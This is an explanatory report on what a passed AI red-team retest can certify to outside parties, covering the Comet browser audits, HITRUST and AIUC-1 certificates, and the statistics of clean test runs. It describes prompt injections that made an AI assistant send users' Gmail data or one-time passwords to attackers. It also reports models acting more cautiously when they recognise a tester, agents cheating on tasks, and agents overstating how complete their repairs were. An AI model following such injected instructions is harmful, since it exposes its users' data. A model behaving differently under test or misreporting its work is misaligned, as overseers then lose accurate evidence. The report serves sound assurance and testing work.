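# What a Passed AI Red-Team Retest Can Certify to Outside Parties

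## What a red-team retest is and what the resulting letter says

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as a hostile or careless user might. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and from there to computer security. AI red-teamers try to get a chatbot to produce what its maker has forbidden, or to make an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as opening web pages or sending email) act against its own user.

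In a red-team retest, the testers attack the system again after the developer has fixed the problems they found. If the attacks now fail, the developer gets a letter, report or certificate. Most readers of that document are customers, insurers and regulators who had no part in the test, and they are usually called relying parties.

The company under test normally chooses and pays the tester. Credit-rating agencies and financial auditors work on the same terms, and their history bears on whether the payment biases the verdict. How the engagement was run also limits what even an unbiased tester can put in the letter.

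### One engagement, from scope to letter

In April 2025 the AI search company Perplexity was preparing to launch Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant in its sidebar. The assistant can read the open page and the user's browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) is the firm's account of the work.

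The client and tester first agree on the scope of the test, meaning the exact system, version, tools, data and kinds of attack it will cover. Part of an AI product often belongs to somebody else. The first question in a scoping guide on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is whether the product calls a model through an outside provider. If it does, the provider may change the model after the test ends.

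The two sides also agree on rules of engagement, a practice AI testers took from penetration testing, the older practice of breaking into computer networks at their owners' request. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), from the body that writes the payment-card industry's security rules, gives an example in which an online clothes retailer and its tester agree to work outside peak hours, and that no more testing is necessary once the tester has pulled data out of either database or taken control of a server. Stopping at that point saves money, but it may leave a second way in that nobody has looked for, and the tester will not look for it when retesting the findings.

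The testers then attack the system. Trail of Bits first mapped how the assistant's tools carry data between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. Its testers then wrote web pages containing prompt injections, which are pieces of text that an AI system reads as content but follows as instructions. The injections used four techniques, which were fake instructions for summarising the page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake user requests. The testers built five working exploits from these. In each, when a user asked the assistant to summarise the attacker's page, it sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. One page told the assistant to visit an "abuse detection page" and copy out all its text for verification, but the address redirected to the user's inbox.

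The tester writes up the findings and ranks them by severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. The ranking determines which flaws are retested. In its guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council expects a retest report to cover the flaws that need repair, which may mean only those ranked medium or high. For tests run from inside the network, the client sets those ranks itself.

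The client then makes its repairs and the tester checks them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the process into fifteen steps, the last two being improvement and follow-up. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, also includes a retest after the fixes. Firms follow this sequence less strictly in practice. According to Trail of Bits' *Anatomy of a report*, which is partly an advertisement, the firm includes a review of fixes in its reports, while competitors sell that review separately or skip it. The client decides whether to publish the report.

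For Comet, the account of the repairs comes from Perplexity, the client. Its security lead credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". In its own post, Trail of Bits refers readers to a blog post and a research paper in which Perplexity explains how it addressed the findings. The Trail of Bits post gives no retest results, so an outsider cannot learn from it whether the testers tried their exploits again and saw them fail.

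### What the second test covers

The payment-card rules show that a retest can be narrow and still fully meet its purpose. Under Requirement 11.4.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a business must correct exploitable weaknesses in line with its own assessment of the risk, and penetration testing "is repeated to verify the corrections." This wording is from version 4.0.1, which the PCI Security Standards Council (2026) still described as current in June 2026, while asking the industry whether to revise it. The Council's model retest report accordingly has five headings, with none for new findings: a summary, the date of each test, the original findings, and the results of the retest.

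The PCI Security Standards Council recognizes the limits of this. It warns in its 2015 guidance that a tester who finds a flaw in one part of an application may not have found every instance of it. After large repairs or long delays, the whole system may need a new test, depending on a risk assessment. In the current standard, the Council also denies that one can pass or fail a penetration test. The best outcome is a list of flaws the owner did not know about, and a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. A clean first test should therefore worry a customer, even though a clean retest is the result the client pays for.

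A fresh test uses attacks that the people who made the fixes did not have, so they cannot have tailored the fixes to those attacks. A periodic retest happens on a fixed schedule. The card rules require penetration tests at least every twelve months and after any significant change, while AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, requires testing every quarter. If a periodic retest reuses old attacks, it shows only whether the holes they found are still closed.

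With AI systems, the difference between replaying an attack and trying a new one is unusually large, because rewording an attack slightly can change the result. One of the Comet exploits succeeded with a false system warning that contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers at Trail of Bits corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer could block an exploit like that with a very superficial repair, and a tester who replayed the original text would have to record it as fixed.

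A later attack on Comet was also retested. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack they reported to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and were testing on their own initiative. They put instructions in a Reddit comment, and when a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant fetched a one-time password from the user's Gmail and posted it as a reply. Perplexity had a first fix in place by 27 July, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. The vulnerability appeared to be fixed in another test on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack.

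An honest tester could have signed a letter on 13 August that was accurate about the attack just replayed but a poor guide to similar attacks. Neither account shows the April exploits working again, so the episode does not prove that the April repairs had failed. Perplexity may well have closed every gap that Trail of Bits found. The July attack was a new instance of the same weakness, which is that the assistant follows instructions on the page it is reading.

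### Who knows what, and who signs what

Three parties have a stake in the letter, and each lacks information that the others have. The client knows how it built the product, what it kept out of scope, what it has changed since the test and whether an earlier tester gave it a worse report. The tester knows which attacks it tried, for how long, and how close the failed ones came to succeeding, but it knows nothing about versions released after its last day. The relying party knows how it plans to use the product, including which data it will connect and which permissions it will grant, and what a failure would cost. It usually knows nothing about the test beyond what is in the letter.

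*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) sets out the five roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. One party is responsible for the thing being examined, one measures it, one commissions the engagement, one gives an independent conclusion, and the intended users rely on that conclusion. A company that hires its own red team is both the responsible party and the commissioning party.

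The term "red-team" is ambiguous about who did the work. Spring and Bawa, writing for the US cybersecurity agency CISA in *AI Red Teaming*, use it to mean evaluation by a third party, while the Japan AI Safety Institute also counts tests that a developer runs with its own staff.

The documents that come out of all this look alike on a vendor's website and differ a good deal:

- A tester's letter is the attacking firm's own statement of what it tested, when, and which findings it now considers closed.
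- In a report of agreed procedures, a practitioner carries out a list of checks settled in advance, states what each one turned up, and offers no overall conclusion.
- An auditor's opinion is a professional judgement on evidence measured against stated criteria. SOC 2, a report that software buyers often ask their suppliers for, contains an accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's controls over security and sometimes over related matters such as privacy.
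- A certificate is a certifying body's declaration that a company or product has met a published standard, usually for a fixed term.
- Accreditation is a further body's finding that the certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditor does not vouch for any particular company that the certifier has passed.

Auditors can also give two levels of assurance. Brown explains that an auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, while one giving limited assurance states only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. Brown runs an AI audit firm and has an interest in the older profession's methods prevailing, but he acknowledges that for AI they lack agreed criteria for how a system should behave and a settled way to decide how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

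### A sample letter, clause by clause

HITRUST (2025), an American organisation that certifies information security, publishes a sample of the letter it issues for AI systems. The sample is dated 12 December 2025 and addressed to an invented company, Chinstrap Penguin Corp.

The scope clause, which comes first, covers a customer portal, two company sites, a data centre and the portal's "underlying AI models". HITRUST does not name the models or give their versions. The attached description names the brand of database and the operating system, but its only details about the AI are that the portal uses one predictive and one generative type of model, that their design is confidential, and that confidential data went into their training, tuning or prompts. A customer cannot tell from this whether the model in use today is the one that was in place during the assessment.

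To be certified, a company must already hold HITRUST's basic security certificate for the same scope and reach the minimum score on a set of requirements specific to AI security. The company supplies the scores, an outside assessor from HITRUST's authorised list validates them, and HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work. The assessor interviews staff, inspects evidence such as logs and policies, and observes on site or by video, but does not have to repeat a control to see whether it works. A requirement earns full marks when roughly 90 to 100 per cent of its elements are in place.

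The letter does not report that anyone attacked the system. Red-teaming appears in one of the underlying requirements. HITRUST's draft wording requires the company to carry out security assessments, such as red-teaming or penetration testing, before it deploys new models and at least once a year. The company must then take whatever measures it deems necessary. The assessor samples the resulting reports to confirm that this happened. A relying party therefore learns that an assessor confirmed the company holds a test report and that HITRUST checked that confirmation, but the letter does not include the report's findings.

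Eight assertions by the company's management follow, including that it answered every inquiry honestly, handed over complete records, and disclosed all the deficiencies it knows of, even those it thinks too expensive to fix. An outsider cannot verify any of these, and an assessor would struggle to verify the last. If management lied, the scores may be wrong even if the assessor's procedure was sound.

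HITRUST presents the assessment as one input to a company's management of AI risk, not a substitute for the rest. The assessment covers only security, so it excludes fairness, privacy and safety (defined by HITRUST as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals).

The certificate lasts one year from the date of the letter, provided that no security event gives someone unauthorised access to the assessed environment and there is no significant change in the company's policies, practices, controls or processes that might affect its ability to meet the criteria. If either condition fails, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate. The conditions don't mention replacing the model, so whether that counts as a significant change would have to be settled afterwards.

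### Five things an outsider might conclude

A reader who learns that a system "passed its red-team retest" could take away any of the following, from the narrowest claim to the widest:

1. The developer closed these failures.
2. This version resisted these attacks.
3. New attacks will rarely work.
4. The deployed product is safe.
5. The company is careful.

A retest of earlier findings is direct evidence that the developer fixed those failures, at least in the form in which the tester replayed them. To say that the repaired version resisted the full set of attacks, the tester also has to rerun the attacks that failed the first time, because a repair can introduce a new vulnerability.

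The claim that new attacks will rarely work is a prediction about attacks nobody has tried yet. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and its results are a snapshot under specific conditions. A fresh test gives the prediction some support, depending on the number and variety of attacks.

The safety of the deployed product also depends on everything outside the retest's scope. According to CSET, most exercises test a model in isolation, whereas an application built on it may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service and fail where they connect. A safe product must also avoid harms that a security tester did not look for.

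The claim that the company is careful is about the organisation rather than the product. The HITRUST letter bears more directly on this claim than on the others, as does certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Neither makes the narrower claims true. Brown points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results.

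## How much a pass can show: one AI agent tested, fixed and tested again

Statistics can help estimate how often a new attack will work on a repaired system, provided the tester ran the right kind of test. In an invented example, a furniture retailer has an AI agent that talks to customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An outside tester attacks the agent 500 times, trying each time to extract an undeserved refund or another customer's address, and 20 attacks succeed. The retailer's developers make repairs, the tester replays those 20 attacks, and none succeeds. The retailer then sends its insurer a letter from the tester confirming that the agent passed its retest.

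The insurer has seen only the letter. It wants to know how often the agent will fail against attacks that the retailer's developers have never seen.

### What replaying 20 attacks leaves open

Before the repairs, the tester's best estimate of the agent's failure rate was 20 in 500, or 4 per cent. A different sample of attacks could have given a different figure, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 6 per cent.

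How the rate has changed since then depends on the repair. Perhaps the developers found that the agent believed anyone who claimed to be a manager, so they had ordinary software check the order and approve refunds instead. New attacks of that kind would then almost never work. Or perhaps they added a filter that blocks the wording of the 20 successful attacks, in which case new attacks would still succeed about 4 per cent of the time. All 20 replayed attacks fail either way, so the insurer can't tell which repair was made, and the failure rate for unseen attacks could be anywhere from near zero to about 4 per cent. It could be a little higher if the first 500 attacks happened to be weak or the repair introduced a new vulnerability. A description of the repair would help the insurer more than the replay result.

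The retailer also can't add the 480 attacks that failed in the first test to the 20 that failed in the retest and advertise that the repaired agent resisted all 500, because the tester hasn't rerun the 480 on it.

### Fresh attacks and the rule of three

Suppose instead that the tester waits for the developers to finish, writes 500 new attacks in the same way as before, and finds that none works. Let p be the agent's true failure rate on such attacks, so that each attack has probability 1 − p of not working. If the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the probability that none of n attacks works is (1 − p)^n, where n is 500 in this case.

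At the old rate of 4 per cent, a clean run of 500 would happen about once in 700 million tests, so the insurer can forget about the superficial filter. Lower rates are harder to rule out. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The borderline rate solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 attacks, the bound is just under 0.6 per cent. It can be approximated as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the idea behind it in 1983.

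The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure. If the true rate were above 0.6 per cent, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. The true rate may well be far lower, even zero. The insurer can't read the 95 per cent as the probability that this agent is good enough, because that also depends on how common bad agents are.

With 5,000 fresh attacks, the number of scenarios in the test bank behind the AIUC-1 certificate, the bound falls to 0.06 per cent. If the retailer's agent has 100,000 conversations a day and every one is an attack of the tested kind, that still allows up to 60 failures a day. Most real conversations are not attacks. If one in a hundred is, the limit drops to about four failures a week. An insurer may be happy to cover those if each costs the price of a lamp, but would be less willing if each leaked an address.

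At a failure rate of 0.06 per cent, a persistent attacker who makes 5,000 independent tries has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, since the same equation gives a 5 per cent chance that none succeeds. However many attacks a tester runs, a clean result can't rule out an agent that would probably fail against an attacker who tries equally often.

Ruling out rare failures therefore takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 59 per cent chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. It takes about 30,000 if the harm rate is one in 10,000, but only 299 if it is one in 100. Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The argument is right for common failures, since seven of the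 eight test suites in the paper have at least 299 prompts.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate, and who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. If the higher rate is one in 100, the regulator needs 915 clean trials to accept that the model has the lower one. The number rises to 9,204 for a rate of one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. Few buyers of a customer-service agent will pay for a test of that size.

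### Attacks that resemble one another

All of this assumed that the attacks were independent. In practice, testers often produce thousands of attacks by writing a few dozen and varying each one. Suppose the 5,000 attacks on the retailer's agent fall into 50 families of 100, where every attack in a family uses the same lie in slightly different words. An agent that resists one version will probably resist the others, so the tester learns little from the hundredth.

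The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 100 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 5,000 by 30.7 gives about 163, so the 5,000 attacks provide about as much evidence as 163 independent ones. Using 163 instead of 5,000 in the formula raises the bound from 0.06 to 1.8 per cent.

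Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't produce a true number of trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate and these rates vary smoothly around the average. For the retailer's 50 families, with the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 0.64 per cent.

The gap between 0.64 and 1.8 per cent comes from different assumptions about where the weaknesses lie. The higher figure is about right if the agent is immune to most attack families and gives in to a few of them roughly 30 per cent of the time. Most of a hundred versions of the same lie are then redundant, since a handful would have exposed the weakness. The lower figure comes from the beta-binomial model, in which some families have a small chance of working and it takes many versions to catch them. If every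 family either worked completely or not at all, the tester would have only 50 pieces of evidence and the bound would be 5.8 per cent. All three figures are at least ten times the naive one, but an insurer can't choose among them unless the tester reports how it built the attacks.

Developers seldom publish the necessary data. In nine public safety disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that gave information about correlation. That result was Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

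The same problem is worse with human attackers. An expert who sends the agent a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires someone else to start again from the beginning. But one trial of this kind can be strong evidence. Suppose an expert campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is acceptable improve ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence where the harm rate is one in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a real campaign. Still, a letter reporting three separate failed campaigns by good attackers could deserve more trust than one reporting 5,000 automated passes.

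### What a pass is worth to someone who sees only the pass

The insurer sees letters from many companies and wants to know what share of the agents with a pass are sound, meaning good enough to insure. Suppose 70 per cent of all agents are sound before testing, a sound agent passes 95 per cent of the time, and an unsound one passes 20 per cent of the time. These numbers, like the retailer, are invented.

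Out of 1,000 agents, 700 are sound, and 665 of those pass. Of the 300 unsound agents, 60 pass. So 665 of the 725 passes, or 92 per cent, belong to sound agents. By Bayes' rule, the insurer's confidence after a pass depends on its confidence beforehand and on how much more often sound agents pass than unsound ones. Here they pass 4.75 times as often, so the test is useful, and a pass raises the insurer's confidence that an agent is sound from 70 to 92 per cent.

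If every company can try up to five times, with a different tester each time, and shows the insurer only a pass, nearly every sound agent will get one. An unsound agent fails all five attempts with probability 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, so 67 per cent of unsound agents also get a pass. The insurer's confidence that a passing agent is sound falls to 78 per cent, even though every tester was honest and no test became easier. Bond issuers have similarly been able to collect several credit ratings and publish the flattering ones.

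| How companies obtain the pass | Sound agents with a pass (of 700) | Unsound agents with a pass (of 300) | Chance that an agent with a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Up to five attempts, failures kept secret | 700 | 202 | 78% |
| Every agent passes | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The pass misleads the insurer because the earlier failures are kept secret. If it knew that an agent had failed four times before passing, with no repairs in between, the insurer's confidence that the agent was sound would fall from 78 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, because a sound agent would hardly ever fail four times in a row.

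The 78 per cent depends on the five attempts being independent. If all five testers use much the same attacks, an unsound agent that fails once will probably fail again, so repeated attempts add less to its chance of passing. What the company does between attempts also matters, and a bare pass doesn't show it. A company that fails, fixes the cause and tries again is using the retest as intended, and may have turned an unsound agent into a sound one. If it has only learned what the testers look for, the insurer is worse off than before.

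The retailer's first letter roughly matches the bottom row of the table, where every agent passes and the insurer learns nothing. Almost any development team can block 20 attacks it has in writing, so sound and unsound agents will both pass a replay of them nearly every time.

Testers could measure the rate at which unsound agents pass, the 20 per cent, which is the figure an outsider would most like to know. Kaur proposes a positive control: running the same attacks on a reference system known to have the weakness and reporting how often they expose it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build the reference models this requires but almost never report the results. CSET similarly suggests that testers of a model's guardrails also attack an unguarded version for comparison. Kaur also wants testers to estimate how often their procedure fails an acceptable system, which is harder because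 someone must first establish that the system is acceptable.

### Repairs that stop only the original attack

A repair can block the known attack and leave the weakness in place. The best recent numbers on how often this happens come from software repair. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI agents flawed programs and had some write exploits while others wrote repairs. The programs came from five test environments whose flaws had no published fixes for the agents to look up.

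In 524 stretches of testing, the researchers tried at least one other exploit after a defending agent had stopped the original. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or about 18 per cent. In some stretches the software was still being repaired, and many stretches came from the same working session, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often finished repairs fail. It does show that replaying only the original exploit misses other working exploits often enough to matter. In one pair of repairs that the researchers examined closely, both stopped the original exploit and would have passed a retest limited to it, but only one held up against the additional security tests.

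Heldt and colleagues also had attackers and defenders take turns, and let the attacker read each repair. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That count doesn't show how often the attacker got past a working repair, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. They confirmed at least one case in which the defender stopped the original exploit and the attacker then got past the repair.

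A developer's assurance that a fix is complete may not add much. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the audited records with known scores, and 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks. Heldt and colleagues don't take this as evidence of deliberate deception. AI now writes a good deal of ordinary software, so the retailer's developers may well be repeating an AI agent's claim that the fix is complete.

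These were flaws in conventional programs, where a flaw usually has a definite location in the code. A customer-service agent's tendency to accept plausible lies has no such location, so it is probably no easier to repair.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker has no reason to draw them that way. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stop nearly all of a fixed set of prompt injections can fail up to 50.0 per cent of the time against attackers who adapt. That figure comes from 40 cases in a subset already known to be vulnerable, while the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, so part of the gap reflects the choice of cases. *PIArena* (2026) also reports much higher success for adaptive attacks against nearly all the defences it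 covers.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary by a technology consultant, describes a commercial example. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test a setting in its programming tool Claude Code against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then devised his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample.

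A larger sample of the same scenarios wouldn't have closed this gap. The upper bound is 0.4 per cent if one treats all 720 runs as independent, and about 4 per cent if one counts only the 72 scenarios. Rehberger's result is far above both but contradicts neither, because the firm's zero applied only to those 72 scenarios, and his attack was not among the kinds they covered. Heaton doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and this difference in coverage explains the results without it.

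Kaur makes the same point in general terms. A clean test puts no limit on failures in deployment unless there is some reason to think the test resembles deployment. To check for that resemblance, Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This is evidence against treating these benchmarks as a sample of ordinary traffic. It shows little about whether they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

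### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out who is testing it. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be talking to. When that person seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

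The effects were small on average, so they don't justify throwing out every clean test. But they limit what a bigger test can show. If the retailer's agent recognises the tester's messages and becomes more careful, 5,000 passes show only how it behaves when it is being careful, and another 5,000 would have the same limitation. Kaur adds that a positive control can also mislead if the reference model doesn't notice the test and the model being tested does.

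Specialists disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Both are probably right, since live samples show how the agent treats real customers, but only a deliberate attack will turn up something no customer has tried yet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses test awareness as an issue for fixed tests, which the company supplements with monitoring and adversarial audits.

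### A different model behind the same product

The retailer's agent probably runs on an outside provider's model, which may change after the test. Recent measurements give little support for assuming that another model from the same developer would behave much the same.

Gray Swan, a testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has safety results for 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, so using them is closer to running a fresh test than to replaying an old one. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The two models belong to the same generation, and their reports are dated six days apart. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were much closer, at 0.8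 and 1.1 per cent.

Differences between generations can be larger. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the tracker's score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8 per cent, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 per cent and its Opus 5.5 scored 4.1. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, so the margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it is still clearly better than Opus 5. If the margins for OpenAI's two models are similar, the small gap between them could easily be chance.

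Cheating on a task is a different failure from giving in to an attacker, so none of these percentages would apply directly to the retailer's agent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Even so, a pass for an agent running on Gemini 4 Hydrogen doesn't carry over to Gemini 4 Neon, or the other way round. Switching models might make the agent safer, but the insurer would have no test showing that.

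Gray Swan tests resistance to attack through public competitions in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24 models to break, and 11.4 per cent broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra, and about 25 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

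The testers can also change between tests. CSET lists the composition of the red team among the reasons results shift over time, along with changes to the model and its guardrails. If a first team broke the retailer's agent 20 times and a second team never did, the developers may have fixed the agent well, or the second team may have been less skilled at breaking it.

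## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents with quarterly retests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents for a year, retests them at least every quarter, and arranges insurance in case they fail. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

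Kvist told Goldman that AI agents need something like crash testing: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is independent in the sense that it doesn't build the agents it tests. But the companies that do are its customers, and AIUC also does most of the other jobs in the scheme.

### Fifty-one requirements and six kinds of test

AIUC-1, the standard that an agent must meet, has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The current rules appear in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent on 22 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC attached the 15 July release of the standard, which has 51 requirements in force.

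Most of these concern safeguards and paperwork. The company must keep one customer's data away from another, for example, and have a written plan for a security breach. Six requirements call for outside tests, which should take place at least every three months. They cover:

- attacks such as prompt injection
- harmful outputs, such as deception or high-risk advice
- answers outside the agent's job, such as healthcare advice from a shopping assistant
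- any other dangerous outputs that the company has put on its own list of risks
- hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact
- tool calls, to see whether the agent takes actions or reads data that it shouldn't.

The society domain has no test of its own. Its two requirements cover misuse of the agent for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a company can meet them by implementing or documenting guardrails. Some other requirements are optional, including monitoring the agent by risk category and flagging its riskiest outputs for human review.

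AIUC-1 uses a bank of more than 5,000 test scenarios drawn from real incidents. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the bank grows every quarter, and human testers add attacks that a script can't easily reproduce, such as manipulating an agent over several steps. Mindgard sells AI security testing and recommends its own product in the article, but it acknowledges that the 5,000 scenarios are not 5,000 techniques, because one category can hold many versions of the same attack. The same grouping of attacks into families weakened the retailer's test, and it means that a clean run would not justify the 0.06 per cent bound for independent attacks. Some scenarios will also matter little to a given agent, since an agent that answers the phone and one that runs code have different weaknesses.

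Testing with a growing bank of scenarios is better than only replaying old failures. If AIUC adds 200 scenarios in the spring, a company can't have tailored its winter repairs to them, so those 200 are a small fresh test. The older scenarios mainly show whether anything has got worse. Outsiders would learn the most from a quarterly report that gave the results for the new scenarios separately.

None of the 51 requirements sets a pass mark, so a reader of the certificate can't tell from them whether passing means that no attack worked, that few enough worked, or that the company had fixed every serious problem by the end. AIUC describes the certificate and recertification further on separate web pages. Mindgard reports that AIUC publishes no repair procedure or grace period for companies that fail a quarterly test. Mindgard believes a failure puts the certificate at risk, and it advises companies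 to ask their auditor about this beforehand.

The missing procedure matters to anyone relying on the certificate halfway through its year. The agent may have passed both quarterly tests so far, or it may have failed the second and been retested after AIUC let the company make repairs. The certificate could be valid in either case, unless AIUC has a rule that excludes the latter.

Mindgard also advises companies to keep testing between the official tests, so that they "fail privately (with time to remediate)". That is sensible if they use the time to fix the causes of their failures rather than to learn how to pass the test.

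### From gap assessment to certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance and Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, publish the same account of how certification starts. Most organisations take four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells an AI customer-service agent, gives the later stages as technical testing and a final audit report. With AIUC's own description of the last stage, the sequence is:

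1. The client and its assessors settle which agents to examine. A company with several usually starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail.
2. AIUC's team carries out a gap assessment, going through the client's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures to see what is missing.
3. AIUC's team works with the client to close the gaps.
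4. AIUC attacks the agent.
5. An accredited auditor examines the evidence that the client's controls exist and work.
6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

The client makes repairs at two points in this sequence. The repairs in step 3 come before the technical test, so they raise no special problem. If the client adds a limit on refunds in week two and AIUC attacks the agent in week five, the attack is a real test of the limit, as long as the client hasn't seen the scenarios.

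Repairs after the technical test are harder to interpret. According to Mindgard, a client has to show either that its controls withstood the attacks or that it fixed the vulnerabilities and had them retested. A certificate can therefore go to an agent that resisted every attack or to one that failed 300 scenarios, was repaired and then passed. If AIUC only replays those 300, the second agent could have passed with the same superficial filter that would have satisfied the retailer's tester.

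The quarterly tests are AIUC-1's best defence against that. A superficial filter might pass a replay in January, but it also has to pass whatever AIUC adds to the bank in April, July and October. An ordinary retest letter doesn't come with later tests. The insurer should therefore have more confidence in an agent that has held a certificate for nine months than in one certified last week, as long as the agent passed in each quarter.

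AIUC's part in the repairs is more awkward. When it attacks the agent two weeks later, it is also testing its own advice, and a bad result would reflect on its staff. Separate teams for advice and testing might reduce this problem. The advice may well make the product safer, since AIUC's staff have probably seen more failing agents than the client has.

### Who does which job

| Job | Who does it |
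|---|---|
| Writing and updating the standard | AIUC, with outside advisers |
| Choosing the agent and the scope | The client |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing the auditor | The client |
| Finding gaps and helping to close them | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent, at first and every quarter | AIUC |
| Auditing the client's controls | The accredited auditor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
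| Designing and pricing the insurance | AIUC |
| Paying insured claims | An insurance company |

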